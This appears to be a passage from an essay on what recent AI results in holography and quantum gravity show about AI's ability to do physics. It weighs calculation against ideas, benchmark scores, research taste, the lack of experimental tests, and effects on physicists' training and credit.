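But the method Claude needed may have only recently become available. OpenAI's exact result for sphere packing appeared in August, so if Claude adapted that proof, specialists would have had only about three months to do the same. The result would be more impressive if Claude used an older method, because specialists would have overlooked for years that it applied to this problem.

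Only b made progress in a field that had stalled. The modular bootstrap was already advancing. Quantum gravity as a whole has been held back mainly by a lack of experimental evidence, and neither result supplies any.

### Ideas or computation?

Before von Hippel saw Claude's nine-loop amplitude, he wanted to see a model solve a problem that was hard to compute. He thinks progress in mathematics comes from new ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. The difficulty of a computational problem is easier to judge, because researchers know in principle how to solve it and can estimate the work in advance.

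Finding the amplitude was a computational problem with a clear method. On his blog, 4gravitons, he concluded that solving it "doesn't tell you much about whether AI can achieve field-defining breakthroughs". He thought it showed a lot about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do. For comparison, he gave $15 million as the cost of OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

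By this distinction, b was mainly a computational problem. Some steps required ideas, such as finding a cutoff that preserves supersymmetry, but nobody doubted that calculating the three-loop diagrams would give the answer.

Proving the exact limit required an idea, because computer calculations of the spinless bound at larger and larger c cannot prove what its slope will be in the limit, and no paper had listed the steps of a proof. The limit is probably the one for Virasoro symmetry, in which case Claude also could not simply reuse the sphere-packing proof.

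The idea came from a neighbouring subject, though, and Hartman and colleagues had linked the two subjects in 2019. Models may be unusually good at such transfers because they are trained on a wide range of work in both fields. Human researchers also make progress this way, so the achievement isn't trivial. The exact limit is therefore better evidence than b that AI can supply ideas, but it is not evidence that AI can invent a new framework.

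### Did Claude do the decisive work?

In October, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, the astrophysicist Adam Frank objected in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) that people had given the AI both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The same is true of Claude's results, which built on years of published work.

Any physicist could have built on the same work. Physicists had most of it for years without finishing either problem, so the work alone cannot have been sufficient. Frank's point matters more for the future, because if AI depends on people for its problems, it could solve them faster than people can think of good new ones.

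It is also unclear whether someone at Anthropic suggested a crucial step. 虎嗅网 reports that copies of Claude each worked through every step of the Hawking-Page calculation independently and compared their answers, but this doesn't establish who chose the method. Claude probably did the decisive work.

### From answering questions to finding them

The best evidence that models can solve well-posed physics problems comes from a test called TheoPhysEval. In the spring of 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a model a problem that he had solved but never published. Its answer was wrong but closer than he expected. He and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then collected 50 unpublished problems from other physicists, in subjects from classical physics to cosmology. Each would take a leading specialist about a day to solve.

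According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the leading models could solve about 60 per cent of the problems in September. Once the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent. Raju's group showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. The model replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and it was usually right. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and the problem it missed was something of a trick question. Each correct answer cost less than $3 on average.

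Raju does not plan a second version of the test. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he told Kagan-Kans. The test did not measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. According to 虎嗅网, one question in the paper about the test is why AI has not yet led a breakthrough in theoretical physics when it solves problems so well.

*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) argues that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter and what form a question should take. In 1983, for example, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange pattern in how electrons conduct in a strong magnetic field. A direct calculation would have meant tracking a vast number of interacting electrons, which no computer can do. Laughlin instead guessed a formula for their joint quantum state that had the right symmetry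 and behaved correctly in limiting cases. His guess was right and won him a Nobel Prize.

Other physicists had already turned the vague questions behind Claude's two problems into well-posed ones. Aharony and colleagues had reduced a question about an entire gauge theory to the sign of one number, and Hellerman had shown how one symmetry of the partition function could limit every theory of gravity in three-dimensional AdS.

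Low scores on popular physics tests had suggested that AI models were below graduate level. Sous and physicists at Yale regraded the answers and found that many of the tests were faulty and that the best models were close to the maximum score. A judgement about AI's ability to choose problems could also be wrong because of a faulty test.

In *The short age of dragon riders* (Tilloy, 2026), published the day before Anthropic's full account, the physicist Antoine Tilloy judges that the public models are better than most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical tasks. He thinks they still lack research taste, and that the best researchers ask better questions and are better at escaping dead ends. But he believes this advantage is unlikely to last, because developers can train models on tasks with checkable answers. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts, so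 it could exceed human ability.

This training works best on tasks that depend least on taste. A computer can check a model's proof within minutes, but the value of a question may take decades to emerge. Physicists needed 23 years just to learn the answer to the question about b. According to 虎嗅网, quantum gravity has held out longer than mathematics because it lacks a quick and impartial way to judge results.

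Tilloy could still be right. A model's taste might improve as a side effect of solving many problems, as people's does, or developers could reward a model for asking questions whose answers prove useful in other work. Even Oppenheim, who rejected the theory of gravity that Chandrasekaran developed with GPT-6 Astra, thinks it is "likely only a matter of time" before AI succeeds in quantum gravity.

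Physicists who work closely with AI also disagree. At a meeting reported by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, disputed Schwartz's view of how far AI can advance physics. Asking questions is "at least so far, 100% our domain", he said. He argued that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while the best physicists depart from it.

Claude's results do not settle this disagreement. There was no consensus about the sign of b for Claude to repeat, so the result shows that a model can go beyond its training data. But Claude was answering someone else's question. It came closest to choosing its own question in August, with the zeta-function result.

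### Does slow calculation hold physics back?

Even if AI only ever answers well-posed questions, it could transform physics, provided such questions take up most of physicists' time. How much of their time these questions take varies greatly, even within quantum gravity.

Emre Onur Kahya, a Turkish physicist, spent a year of his doctorate doing about 500 pages of quantum gravity calculations by hand. In October he reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had redone the work in 10 hours and found mistakes in the original, though none that changed its conclusion. Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes at MIT, describes a very different kind of work, in which he may have done 95 per cent of the job by the time he can start calculating, according to 虎嗅网.

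Suppose a research project takes 100 days. If 90 of those days are spent on calculation, an AI that calculates instantly cuts the project to 10 days, so a researcher can complete ten times as many projects in the same time. If only five days are spent on calculation, the project still takes 95 days, and the researcher can complete only about 5 per cent more projects, however fast the AI calculates.

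This estimate treats thinking and calculating as separate, but they aren't. A physicist who can test an idea in an hour will discard bad ideas sooner, so the thinking may take less time too. Maldacena, whose proposal of holographic duality underlies both of Claude's problems, told Kagan-Kans that physicists find AI useful for "calculations that in the past were maybe too long". Being able to do such calculations can change what physicists attempt, as well as how quickly they finish.

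虎嗅网 reports that in the first ten months of 2026, physicists posted about 30 per cent more papers in high-energy theory to the field's main preprint server than in the same period of 2025. In the previous 20 years, annual growth had never exceeded 8 per cent. It adds that many of the papers are rough and that nobody can read them all. The increase is therefore poor evidence that understanding has grown. If the time physicists save in producing papers now goes into reading and checking them, research is no faster overall.

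### A result in holography and a theory of our universe

Faster calculation would not remove the largest obstacle in quantum gravity, which is the difficulty of testing theories by experiment. With present technology, a machine that could observe the quantum effects of gravity directly would have a radius of hundreds of light years, according to 虎嗅网. Proposals for indirect tests have not yet produced much.

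Without such evidence, a theory is only a candidate, because it can be free of contradictions and still not describe nature. Marcela Carena, who heads Canada's Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, makes this argument in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article.

A theory must also be tested against observation, as general relativity was. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, recalls that Einstein first used it to explain a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, a drift of about 43 arcseconds per century. The theory also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as expected from Newton's physics. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this during the 1919 eclipse, and later observations with much better instruments confirmed it.

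Claude's results contain no number that an astronomer could check in this way. Both describe idealised universes, not ours.

The two results settle real questions within holography, but either would become progress towards a theory of our universe only if someone showed that the same conclusion holds with realistic matter and an accelerating expansion. Experimental evidence would then require the theory to predict something measurable and an instrument to detect it.

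A revolution is therefore more likely to start in parts of physics where experimental data already exist and calculation is the main delay, such as collider physics. A faster calculation there can lead directly to a test.

### What physicists expect to change

The most immediate effect may be on training. Students have learned physics by doing long calculations, which taught them how to get an answer and how to recognise a plausible one. Tilloy thinks models can now do most of the technical work that doctoral students used to do every day. A calculation like b could once have been the core of a doctoral thesis. Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now, according to 虎嗅网.

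Other physicists are more hopeful. Igor Klebanov, a professor at Princeton, told the New York Times that his students talk to AI around the clock and are too excited to sleep properly. Michael Brenner, who teaches at Harvard and leads AI research for science at Google, wishes he were starting graduate school now. Brenner's job gives him a reason for optimism, and others also have ties to AI companies. Schwartz writes guest posts for Anthropic, and Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who runs AI agents day and night, has a free subscription from OpenAI. But Raju, who is much more worried, also spent part of 2026 at Google DeepMind.

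Nobody yet knows how students will learn to judge results if they no longer practise producing them. Checking an AI's work could teach some of the same skills. Karch sends GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers each day, and it comments on nearly every one. 虎嗅网 cautions that a model asked to find faults will always find some, so a physicist still has to decide which matter.

There is already friction over credit. Von Hippel had assumed that a company would speak to the scientists involved before trying a problem from his list. Anthropic contacted Dixon only after Claude had calculated the nine-loop amplitude, which left von Hippel feeling "blindsided". He has since asked the company to contact the relevant scientists before trying any of the others. Otherwise, a group could spend years preparing a calculation, only for a company that read its papers to get the result first.

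Sarah Demers, a physicist at Yale, is leading an effort to write an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). Physicists have also begun to credit AI models in their papers. Witten has acknowledged Claude Opus in recent papers, and Maldacena thanked OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026.

Competition from AI may also affect which problems physicists choose and how openly they discuss them. A well-posed problem with a checkable answer used to be a safe project, but now a company can solve it first. Tilloy advises colleagues to leave the technical work to the models and concentrate on more abstract questions. Kagan-Kans suggests that physicists might calculate less and return to older, more conceptual ways of working.

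Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, has responded by hurrying to finish her current work before an AI does, she told the New York Times. She gives few details about it so nobody can type the idea into a new model and publish first.
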